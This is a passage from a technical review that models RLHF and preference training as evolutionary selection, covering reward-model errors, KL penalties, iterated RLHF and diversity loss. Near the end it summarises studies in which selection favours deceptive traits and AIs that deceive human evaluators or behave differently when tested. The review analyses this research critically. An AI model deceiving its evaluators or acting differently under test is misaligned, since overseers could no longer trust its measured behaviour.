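In a test closer to ordinary preference training, they retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds of 500 responses each. A helpfulness reward made half the picks and a safety classifier made the other half. This kept both qualities at competitive levels, whereas training on either reward alone improved one quality and harmed the other. About 60 percent of the word pairs in the output were distinct, compared with 47 to 49 percent for the single rewards. But a response can be both helpful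 and safe, so these results don't show that two separate kinds of answer survived. They also don't show that alternating rewards is better than averaging them, because the experiment didn't test an averaged reward.

### Why averaging restores a single winner

Averaging the groups' rewards gives each response one fixed score, $\bar r(y)=\sum_k q_k r_k(y)$. That score does not depend on how common the response is, so the response with the highest average reward takes over, as it would under any single reward.

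Switching rewards between rounds has the same effect as averaging them. If helpfulness judges make all the picks in one round and safety judges do so in the next, each response's log-fitness adds up over the rounds. The biological equivalent is *fluctuating selection*, in which conditions change between generations. In organisms with one copy of each gene, fluctuating selection does not by itself preserve several types, because the type with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually replaces the others.

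Suppose 60 percent of judges favour X, 40 percent favour Y, and the gap is 1 for both, with $\eta=1$. If a judge is drawn at random for every pick, X settles at 72 percent. If one judge from the same mix is instead drawn for each whole round, the log-odds in favour of X rise by 0.2 per round on average, and after 50 rounds Y typically has less than 0.01 percent.

Developers could also let two parties filter the same responses one after the other. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Owner", who selects what the model learns from, followed by a "Public", who selects which outputs stay in circulation. If some responses are best for both, only those survive. If no response is best for both, the paper concludes that the Owner's favourites survive and the Public only chooses among them.

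That conclusion about the Owner is doubtful. With large pools of candidates, two filters in a row multiply a response's probability by $e^{r_O+r_P}$ before rescaling, where $r_O$ and $r_P$ are the Owner's and the Public's rewards. Suppose the Owner scores X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while the Public scores them at 0 and 1. Y has the higher total and takes over, although the Owner prefers X. Preventing this would require keeping the Public's picks out of the next round, which would leave the Public with no influence.

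The paper's language-model test does not settle the question. When preferences about length conflicted, responses converged on about four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear whether the result falls within that range.

*The Alignment Game* also presents an impossibility theorem. When the two parties' sets of favourites differ, it states, no repeated selection based on Bradley-Terry choices can have all three of these properties:

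- Responses that only the Owner likes best, and responses that only the Public likes best, both keep some probability.
- Exchanging the two parties' rewards does not change the outcome.
- The outcome does not depend on the initial model, as long as that model can produce every response.

Applying two filters in a row adds their rewards together, so it fails to preserve both sets of favourites. But the theorem is too broad if it is meant to cover all schemes of repeated Bradley-Terry choices. For example, if two groups have opposite preferences of equal strength between two responses, and a randomly chosen group makes each pick, the model converges to a 50–50 split with all three properties from any start that gives both responses some probability.

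### Matching the judges' proportions

Developers could instead aim directly for the judges' proportions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with two responses that judges prefer 51 to 49. A model that simply maximizes reward would always give the slightly more popular one. They propose *preference matching*, in which the model's probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry rewards:

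$$p(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_z e^{r(z)}}.$$

They prove that maximizing average reward plus the model's entropy, with equal weight on both, achieves this. Apart from terms that do not change the solution, entropy is the only addition that works.

An ordinary KL penalty carries over the reference model's bias, so the trained model's probabilities don't match the judges' preferences. If judges prefer Y to X 70 to 30, but the reference gives X a probability of 0.9, one exact round with $\eta=1$ still leaves X at 0.79. Repeated rounds eventually overcome this bias, but without an anchor they then exaggerate the preference. Starting from equal probabilities, 100 unanchored rounds with $\eta=1$ would turn a 51–49 preference into a 98–2 split. Under a KL anchor, the equilibrium $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta r/a}$ matches preferences if $a=\eta$ and the initial model gives every response the same probability,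 but no useful language model does this.

That requirement also caused trouble in practice. Almost all possible strings are nonsense, so rewarding entropy over all of them encourages the model to produce nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step.) They therefore applied matching only to responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalized the rest. In this version, the KL divergence between the model and the reward model's preferences fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

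Preference matching and random picks by separate groups can produce the same split between answers. If 51 percent of judges strongly prefer X, 49 percent strongly prefer Y, and a random judge makes each pick, X's long-run share is about 51 percent. Matching reaches that split from a single combined reward, but only at the right selection strength, while picks by separate groups reach it whenever selection is strong.

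Matching preferences is harder when no single reward describes them. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies methods that treat alignment as a game between responses, with payoffs calculated from the probability that judges prefer one response to another. It gives conditions under which the trained model keeps more than one response, but proves that no smooth payoff function can make the model match preferences exactly. Researchers do not yet know how to train a model to match preferences that do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, including cyclic ones.

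## What happens when the reward is wrong or changes with the model?

Selection favours whatever the judges measure. A response with a high measured reward spreads whether or not it is good, so true quality improves only as far as it goes along with the measurement. An equation named after the population geneticist George Price makes this exact, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it from the general equation for selection with mutation. Let $v(y)$ be the true reward of response $y$ and $\bar v_t$ its average in round $t$. In an exact round without an anchor,

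$$\bar v_{t+1}-\bar v_t=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(w,v)}{\bar w_t}.$$

True reward rises as long as fitness and true reward are positively correlated among the responses the model currently produces. The correlation can change sign as the mix of responses changes.

Suppose a model starts with a good answer at 10 percent, a flawed answer at 0.1 percent, and ordinary answers making up the rest. Their true rewards are 2, −1 and 0. The judges score the good and ordinary answers correctly but give the flawed one a 3. With $\eta=1$:

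| Round | Good answer | Flawed answer | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 44.6% | 1.2% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 80.7% | 6.0% | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 16.4% | 2.13 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 64.6% | 35.2% | 2.35 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 19.9% | 80.1% | 2.80 | −0.40 |

At first, selection mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, which the judges correctly prefer. By round 3 few ordinary answers remain, so selection is mainly between the good answer and the flawed one, and the judges wrongly prefer the flawed one. The measured reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would not notice the problem.

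The KL anchor performs much better than the mixture anchor here. With $a=0.5$, it holds the model at its round-2 state, where the true reward is 1.56. A mixture anchor of the same weight, with blending last, lets the flawed answer reach 45 percent and ends with a true reward of −0.29, and no other mixture weight does better than about 0.26. The KL anchor works well because it suppresses responses that were rare in the initial model, as the flawed answer was. For the same reason, it also suppresses rare but excellent responses, and it would help much less against a flaw that was common from the start.

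### How far can a small error move the model?

The judges in that example were wrong by 4 points about one response. Much smaller errors can also change where unanchored training ends, because it keeps only the responses with exactly the highest reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* proves this in Theorem 5.2. If the initial model gives some probability to responses whose reward is below the highest by at most $\theta$, then some error of at most $\theta$ in the reward of any response makes training converge to a limit that shares no responses with the correct one.

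The proof uses an error that raises the rewards of the near-best responses to the old maximum and lowers those of the truly best ones by $\theta$. If the best two responses have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 is enough to reverse their order, and so are errors just above 0.005 in opposite directions. An arbitrarily small error suffices only if some responses have rewards arbitrarily close to the best. A finite list always has a gap between the best reward and the next one down, but the gap may be tiny for an open-ended prompt with thousands of near-equivalent wordings.

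The theorem gives little cause for alarm when reward errors are small. If no reward is wrong by more than $\theta$, the response with the highest measured reward has a true reward within $2\theta$ of the best. When $\theta is small, training can therefore end on entirely different responses with almost no loss in quality, as far as the true reward captures quality. Serious harm requires a large error on some response, and a reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about responses it has rarely seen.

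With a strong enough mixture anchor, small reward errors shift the model only slightly. Theorem 5.3 gives the earlier bound of $\theta\rho/(4(1-\rho))$ on the shift. The bound requires $\rho=K(1-a)$ to be below 1 when judges pick from $K$ candidates. One round of wrong rewards shifts the model by at most $\theta\rho/4$. Each later round multiplies the existing shift by at most $\rho$ and adds a new shift of at most $\theta\rho/4$, and summing this geometric series gives the bound.

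With pairs of candidates, $a=0.75$ and errors of up to 0.1, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the bound is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. But with these values, no response's probability can exceed 1.5 times its initial value, so the model is stable largely because training hardly changes it.

For unlimited candidates, Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that the shift goes to zero as the errors do, but give no rate. They call a process "superalignment" if it keeps raising average fitness and is stable in this sense. The term sounds stronger than it is, because stability here means only that small errors cause small shifts.

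A KL anchor allows a simple bound at every positive weight. Its equilibrium is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta r/a}$, so errors of at most $\theta$ change the log-odds of any set of responses by at most $2\eta\theta/a$. The set's probability therefore changes by at most

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\eta\theta}{2a}\right).$$

With $\eta=1$ and $\theta=0.1$, the bound is 0.07 at $a=0.75$ and 0.46 at $a=0.1$. It approaches 1 as the anchor vanishes, which agrees with Theorem 5.2.

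### Does retraining the reward model help?

Developers can respond to errors in a reward model by collecting new comparisons on the latest model's responses and training a new reward model on them. This is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well it works.

Measuring the error requires knowing the true reward, so a fixed "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. The proxy reward models used in training had 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs), and the language model had 410 million. In each of four iterations, the current language model wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a new proxy learned from the labels. The language model then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps with a very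 weak KL penalty.

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one iteration to the next:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All data so far, a fixed-size sample of it, or only the newest | All data did best; sampling slightly beat using only the newest |
| Reward function | Newest proxy, average of all proxies, lowest score from any proxy, or one proxy with averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies; the average and the lowest score gained most from larger ones |
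| Starting model | Initial model, latest model, or a blend of parameters | The initial model was the most reliable |

With all the data kept and training restarted from the initial model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each iteration. In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the model's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at such distances. Gains levelled off after about three iterations, and a small gap remained after four. The distributions of proxy and gold rewards also moved apart again at high KL in every iteration, which the averages did not fully show.

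Runs that started each iteration from the latest model overoptimized again in the second iteration, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled preference data in the same way but restarted from the initial model improved in every iteration, so the difference came from the starting point.

The replicator equation explains part of this. Log-odds add up over rounds, so a model that continues from its predecessor inherits the effect of every past error. In the six-round example, the flawed answer gained 6 in log-odds over the good one. With the reward corrected, it would lose 3 per round, so two exact rounds would erase the gain. The trained models did not recover so easily. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to entropy falling during long optimization, which left too little variety in the model's outputs for a better reward to act on. That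 resembles Muller's ratchet more than a slow reversal of selection.

Restarting discards the language model's earlier progress, including whatever it learned correctly, and each iteration has to regain it within the same number of steps. Wolf and colleagues warn that this limits how far optimization can go. Their experiments do not measure that limit, because no alternative overtook restarting within four iterations. The blended start improved steadily, especially with larger proxies, and they expect it might eventually match or pass restarting. But the blend does not provide a lasting anchor, because the initial model's share of the starting point shrinks geometrically with each iteration.

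With restarts, each iteration is a new selection experiment on the same initial population rather than another generation. Only the fitness function improves over time.

### Coevolution with the reward model

When the reward model learns from the language model's own outputs, the fitness landscape is no longer fixed. The process is closer to coevolution, in which two populations, such as hosts and parasites, each form part of the other's environment. The responses determine the reward model's new training data, and the updated reward model determines which responses spread next. Under the cyclic preferences discussed earlier, fitness depended only on the current mix of responses, but here it also depends on past mixes, through the data the reward model has learned from.

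Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what ordinary training ignores in this loop. Let $\psi$ be the language model's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. Let $J(\psi,\phi)$ be the average measured reward minus the KL penalty, and $\phi^*(\psi)$ the parameters the reward model reaches after full retraining on the language model's outputs. A small change in $\psi$ then has two effects:

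$$\frac{dJ}{d\psi}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\psi}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi}.$$

The first term is the change in $J$ if the reward model stays fixed. Standard training follows this term alone. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, is the change from retraining the reward model on different outputs.

They show that the steering term acts like a bonus added to each response's reward. The bonus for response $y$ is how much the average measured reward would change if the reward model's training data contained slightly more of $y$. When the reward model overrates $y$, new labels on $y$ lower its score, and typically the scores of similar responses too, so the bonus is negative. Training without the bonus doesn't account for this correction, so it moves towards overrated responses.

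Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse". Training favours low-quality responses with high scores, and feedback on those responses then reinforces the reward model's errors. The term refers to a loss of quality, whereas the population-genetic equations predict a collapse onto a few responses. A model could undergo alignment collapse while still producing many different responses.

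Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, puts the missing term back. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the reward model has parameters, so they approximate it by the effect that training on a response has on that response's own score. For a reward model trained by squared error towards the true reward $U(y)$, the corrected score is

$$r(y)-\gamma\,\bigl(r(y)-U(y)\bigr)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2,$$

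where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and the squared norm measures how easily training can move the score. Suppose a poor response scores 5 but deserves 2, and a better one scores 4 and deserves it. If $\gamma$ times the squared norm is 0.5 for both, the poor response drops to 3.5 and the better one stays at 4.

This approximation saves computation, but it also means the experiments test a safer correction than the one the theory derives. Gauthier and colleagues describe an optimal, foresighted model as naturally self-correcting, but the exact steering term can be positive or negative. If a reward model generalizes badly, correcting its score for one overrated response can raise its scores for others. Maximizing measured reward with perfect foresight would then favour outputs that push the reward model into new errors. The approximate term cannot do this. It uses a squared norm,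 which is never negative, so it always lowers the score of an overrated response.

The correction still needs the true reward, which is unknown in practice. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from how much the reward model's last retraining changed a response's score. If the score fell, the response was probably overrated. Gauthier and colleagues extend both versions of the correction to pairwise comparisons, where the error is the difference between the predicted and true chances of winning.

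They first tried the method on a search for a single point in ten dimensions, with a small neural network as the reward model. The true reward peaked sharply around the target. Standard training approached the peak and then drifted away over 4,000 rounds, while training with the correction, which had access to the true reward, converged to it. When they varied the set-up, collapse was particularly likely if the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. A larger reward model substantially improved standard training.

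In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained for 500 iterations, generating eight responses to each prompt and learning from the one with the highest score. A frozen Llama model supplied the preferences, and only the final layer of the reward model learned from them. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

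| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True preferences in the correction, against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| True preferences in the correction, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first comparison is unfair because the corrected method used the true preferences to choose responses and the standard method did not. Lookahead is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both p-values reflect variation between questions, not between training runs. Since the judge compared only finished models, the win rates cannot show whether the standard run had collapsed.

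Wolf and colleagues found that retraining narrows the gap between measured and true reward, whereas Gauthier and colleagues warn that it can reinforce errors. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this disagreement. In the ten-dimensional experiment, the reward model learned from a moving window of only 50 samples, so it soon had no data from regions the search had left. Wolf and colleagues' most successful runs kept every comparison, and larger reward models did better in both studies. Retraining seems most likely to help when the reward model retains evidence of past errors and has enough capacity to represent the corrections.

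### Judges who are biased or deceived

A judge may favour one model over another regardless of what they write. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, describes training as a game between two models, each of which can give an aligned or a misaligned response. If the responses differ, the judge picks the aligned one, with error rate $\varepsilon$. If both are aligned or both are misaligned, the judge may favour one model. Each model's share of aligned responses follows a continuous replicator equation.

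When the judge has no strong bias toward either model, both become aligned. Mattsson concludes that a strong bias makes the favoured model aligned and the other misaligned. Suppose the judge's error rate $\varepsilon$ is 10 percent and the disfavoured model wins only 5 percent of comparisons between two aligned responses. That model does better by giving misaligned responses, which win 10 percent of the time because of the judge's mistakes.

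However, the stated condition requires an equally strong bias between two misaligned responses, and the conclusion does not follow from it. Once the disfavoured model is misaligned, the favoured one wins 90 percent of the time if it stays aligned and 95 percent if it becomes misaligned too, so it switches. The disfavoured model then gains by switching back to aligned responses, the favoured one follows, and the cycle repeats. Under the replicator equation, the two models cycle around a mixed state indefinitely. Mattsson's outcome does occur if the judge is biased between aligned responses but not between misaligned ones.

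In this game, a judge's bias can make misaligned responses advantageous even when the judge usually recognizes them. This result applies to judges who can tell two models apart. In most preference training, both responses come from the same model, so a preference for one model over another has no effect. A preference for long or confident answers still matters, because it amounts to an error in the reward.

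Tests can also fail to measure what matters. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that each carry a set of traits, called beliefs. Each trait has an effect on test scores and a true value, with a chosen correlation between the two. Models reproduce according to their test scores alone. A trait is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value.

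In the simplest simulations, average final scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation between score and true value, but true value ranged from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one, so good and bad outcomes could not be told apart by score alone. With no correlation, a quarter of the available traits were deceptive, and selection raised their share to 35 percent. Stronger selection brought populations to their final state sooner but barely changed that state. In later versions with mutation, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the evaluators improved and the tests also adapted.

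The share of deceptive traits may have grown less than it appears to in another of Eicher's results. When 10 percent of traits came from a deceptive cluster, 32 percent ended up deceptive. But the neutral cluster had an average value of only 0.1, so it probably contained many traits with negative value and a positive score, which also count as deceptive. The deceptive share would then have started well above 10 percent. The simulations also take the correlation between tests and value as given, so they can show the effects of a poor test but not how poor real tests are.

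Harris considers evolution on a larger scale, among AI systems that design their successors. The types are whole programs instead of responses. Fitness is the amount of computing resources people allocate to a program's descendants, and design replaces mutation. Because no program ever recurs, the population cannot settle into mutation-selection balance. Fitness can even fall forever if every program designs a single, slightly worse successor.

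To guarantee progress, Harris assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only reproduces itself. Locked copies escape the mutation load because their descendants never change. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then converges to the highest level that the programs can reach or approach. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so successful that it outweighs all earlier locked copies, and its low-fitness offspring can repeatedly make up a large share of the population.

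Harris then supposes that people allocate resources to a program partly for its genuine capability and partly because it has deceived them. If the two contributions to fitness are additive and programs pass them on independently, total fitness is highest when both are at their maximum, so evolution drives both to that point. Given unlimited time, this happens even if deception adds only a little to fitness.

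Harris's assumption that capability and deception are independent is a strong one. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. Under Harris's assumptions, total fitness approaches 12. If each unit of deception reduced capability by two units, the best total would be 10, with no deception. If it reduced capability by half a unit, the best total would be 11, with as much deception as possible. In the model, then, selection can favour deception alongside capability, but whether it does so in practice depends on how much deception reduces capability, which nobody has measured here.

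High fitness does not ensure that programs are useful, either. Harris proves that average usefulness converges to its value at the highest fitness if it is a bounded and continuous function of fitness. That value may be low if fitness is a poor guide to usefulness. The proof no longer applies if a single program can do unlimited harm, since even a vanishing share of such programs could outweigh all the others.

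Harris suggests allocating resources by objective, automated tests. In the model, this removes the advantage of deceiving human evaluators because deception is no longer part of the fitness function. The tests could still reward programs for exploiting them. Real programs might also behave differently when they detect a test, but the model omits this, along with communication between programs and any adjustment of their designs to what people do.

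## Do trained models follow these predictions?

Trained models change in the predicted direction, but the predictions are wrong in some details. Diversity usually falls as reward rises, and the KL penalties that developers use are too weak to prevent this. But models also lose answers that should survive according to the equations. There is less evidence on refreshing the reference, because the main experiments compare quality, not diversity.

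### How weak are KL penalties in practice?

With a fixed reference, the exact optimum is $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ before rescaling, where $\beta=1/\eta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A KL anchor leads to the same distribution, with $\beta=a/\eta$.

Recent runs set this weight very low. *Scaling Up RL* used 0.0001 for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. *iGRPO* (2026) compared weights between 0 and 0.001 and settled on 0 to save computation. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) notes that many recent methods omit the penalty and rely on clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model.

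*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of such weights. If the reference model produces two responses equally often, a reward advantage of 0.1 at $\beta=0.001$ makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to strategies, meaning groups of responses that solve a problem in the same way. If the best strategy has share $\nu$ in the reference model, it reaches a share of $1-\varepsilon$ once its reward advantage is at least

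$$\beta\,\ln\frac{(1-\nu)(1-\varepsilon)}{\nu\,\varepsilon}.$$

At $\beta=0.001$, a strategy that starts at 1 percent needs an advantage of only 0.009 to reach 99 percent.

This calculation gives each strategy a single reward, as if it were one response. But if one strategy is right 91 percent of the time and another 90 percent, exact selection among complete responses would remove the wrong answers from both and keep the correct ones in their original proportions, so neither strategy would drive out the other. The strategy formula applies to a model that can switch between strategies but cannot correct the mistakes within one.

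*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same optimum but concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every response keeps a nonzero probability. The probabilities are indeed nonzero, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a probability of 1.7 percent under the reference and a reward of 0.75, and the other had a probability of 0.26 percent and a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the rarer, better answer overtakes the other when $\beta$ falls below 0.13, which is the KL crossover derived earlier for rare responses. In the simulation, the more common answer was ahead at $\beta = 0.15$ and the rarer one at $\beta = 0.10$, as predicted.

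### Equally good answers disappear too

When answers have equal rewards, the formula instead predicts that they will keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by asking it to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0.

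With penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. In most of them, that number was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The training objective explains only part of this, although GX-Chen and colleagues present it as a consequence of the objective. The objective's optimum preserves an initial bias toward 1 but does not increase it. The objective also cannot explain the runs that ended on 2, because every run had the same optimum, in which 1 is more common than 2. Chance combined with the feedback loop that favours common answers is a better explanation.

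Their remedy, called mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. It picks one good answer $z$, usually the one most common in the reference model, and gives every other good answer $y$ the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

If the reference produces 1 nine times as often as 2, then at $\beta=0.01$ the answer 2 gets an extra 0.022 in reward. In many of the runs with this small bonus, the model learned to give the two numbers almost equally often, without losing accuracy.

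*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy based on the current model instead of the reference. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes fitness frequency-dependent and favours outcomes that have become rare. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to counter collapse, and only determines how close the model stays to the reference.

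The losses are smaller on open-ended tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model, then measured the variety of its answers to creative questions. RLOO in the table is closely related to GRPO.

| Training | Reward in training | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
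| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GRPO made the wording about 20 percent more varied and the meaning about 12 percent less varied. The number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, given standard errors of about 0.25. A researcher could report a rise, a fall or no change in diversity from the same run, depending on the measure. None of the three measures shows near-total concentration, but training may have stopped long before the optimum.

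On one drug-design task, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but the molecules were no more varied in structure.

### A reversed KL penalty is a form of mutation

The "reversed KL" in the table swaps the two distributions, so that the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p)$. The machine-learning literature calls this the forward KL and the usual penalty the reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the forward version:

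$$p^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

This is the equilibrium of a mixture anchor, with reward in place of fitness and an anchor weight of $\beta/\Lambda$. The formula's denominator measures how far a response falls short of the best, so the shares of weaker responses follow Haldane's $u/s$. In the earlier example of two equally common responses with rewards 0.1 apart and $\beta=0.001$, the weaker one keeps a share of about 0.5 percent. Under the usual KL penalty, its share is about $4\times10^{-44}$.

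The comparison matters because some training code may apply the forward penalty by accident, as GX-Chen and colleagues note of GRPO. *Scaling Up RL* estimates its penalty from samples as

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}-\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}-1.$$

Averaged over the model's own samples, this penalty equals the usual KL divergence. But if a program differentiates it while holding the samples fixed, the average gradient is that of the forward KL. The penalty would then resemble mutation more than a KL anchor does.

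In practice the resemblance fails for lost responses. Suppose a response had a probability of 0.1 in the reference model and now has a probability of one in a million. The forward penalty raises that probability only when the response is sampled. The increase is then 100,000 times stronger than usual, but with 16 samples per prompt the response almost never appears.

### Does entropy fall as reward rises?

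Several groups have tracked entropy during training. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured the entropy of the first token of each response, which depends only on the prompt. This entropy fell steadily, and the responses became more alike in meaning and style. Training on the high-reward part of the data reduced first-token entropy more than training on the low-reward part, which fits the selection account. However, the two parts contained different examples, so something other than reward could have caused the difference.

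*No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues found in 2025 for training on automatically checked answers:

$$R=k_1-k_2\,e^{H},$$

where $R$ is performance, $H$ is the average entropy per token, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, with diminishing returns. Reducing $H$ from 1 to 0.9 gains about two and a half times as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.

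Exact selection does not require this tradeoff. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90 percent of the time and divides the other 10 percent evenly among ten correct answers. Removing the wrong answer would raise the entropy over answers from 0.56 to 2.30. Removing every wrong answer lowers entropy only if the correct answers alone had less entropy than the initial model's full set of answers. Selection should also stop lowering entropy once every answer is correct, so any further decline must come from drift or from the way the network learns.

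A model can also have low entropy per token without having collapsed onto a few responses. An average of 0.05 nats per token over 1,000 tokens adds up to 50 nats for the whole response, as much as a uniform choice among $5\times10^{21}$ responses. Token entropy therefore doesn't directly measure the number of surviving answers, though many of these responses may differ only in wording.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how training on one sampled token changes entropy at that position. The basic effect follows from the softmax function. Raising the score of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the entropy by

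$$-\delta\,p\,(\log p+H).$$

So rewarding a common token lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and both get the same positive score, the common token is sampled nine times as often, and the average update lowers entropy by $0.16\,\delta$. The same feedback loop therefore operates at the level of a single token, even when the rewards are equal.

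A very weak KL penalty can still slow the decline in entropy. *Scaling Up RL* compared runs with and without a penalty of 0.0001. Entropy dropped sharply early in the run without one, and the penalty reduced the drop. A looser upper limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability also reduced it, as did an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy gets too low. A higher sampling temperature only delayed the decline. With a penalty this weak, the optimum is almost fully concentrated, so the penalty must have worked by changing the path of training and not its endpoint.

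Lost diversity can have causes other than preference training. In an early case, many observers blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, but OpenAI later explained that it had trained the model by imitation, on human-written examples and on model outputs that people had rated highly. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a 2023 forum post, argued that RLHF was not specially to blame. This counts against blaming reinforcement learning in particular, but not against the selection account, because imitating only top-rated outputs is also selection, with a fitness of 1 for the outputs that pass and 0 for the rest.

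### Does refreshing the reference reduce diversity?

The equations predict that diversity falls as a developer updates the reference more often. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared a fixed reference with one updated every round. Updating gave better results on the kind of problem used in training. The paper recommends a stronger tie to the initial model to preserve abilities on other tasks.

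Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced moving references to DPO, provide the closest evidence on diversity. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at several penalty strengths, with and without a moving reference, and measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's responses overlap in wording. The models trained with a moving reference ended up further from their starting point. Models that moved further generally gave less varied responses, but at any given level of diversity, the models trained with a moving reference gave better answers.

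So the moving reference improved quality more for a given loss of diversity. Under DPO, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general test of instruction-following, from 18 to 28 percent. Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the refresh interval from 32 to 1,024 steps, but they judged those runs by the quality of the answers, so the experiments do not show how diversity depends on the interval.

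The dependence should level off, because gradient steps do not reach each round's optimum immediately. Suppose each step closes 1 percent of the remaining gap between the current log-odds and the round's target. In a run of 2,048 steps, the total selection is then:

| Steps between refreshes | Equivalent number of exact rounds |
|---|---|
| 2,048 (never refreshed) | 1.0 |
| 512 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 15.2 |
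| 8 | 19.8 |
| 1 | 20.5 |

Refreshing every 64 steps instead of never multiplies selection by 15. Refreshing more often than that adds little, because the number of steps then limits selection. Someone who compared only short intervals could wrongly conclude that refreshing has no effect on diversity.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares fixed and refreshed references more directly, but for personality traits. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to show traits such as misanthropy, using repeated cycles of DPO with the initial model's responses as the rejected ones. The trait grew stronger over the cycles when each cycle started from the previous model and used it as the reference, but not when each cycle started from the initial model and used that as the reference.

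This is what accumulated selection predicts. But the two versions differed in both their starting point and their reference, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. Ackermann and colleagues (2026) also compared fixed and refreshed references, but by win rate. Neither comparison measures how many different answers remain.

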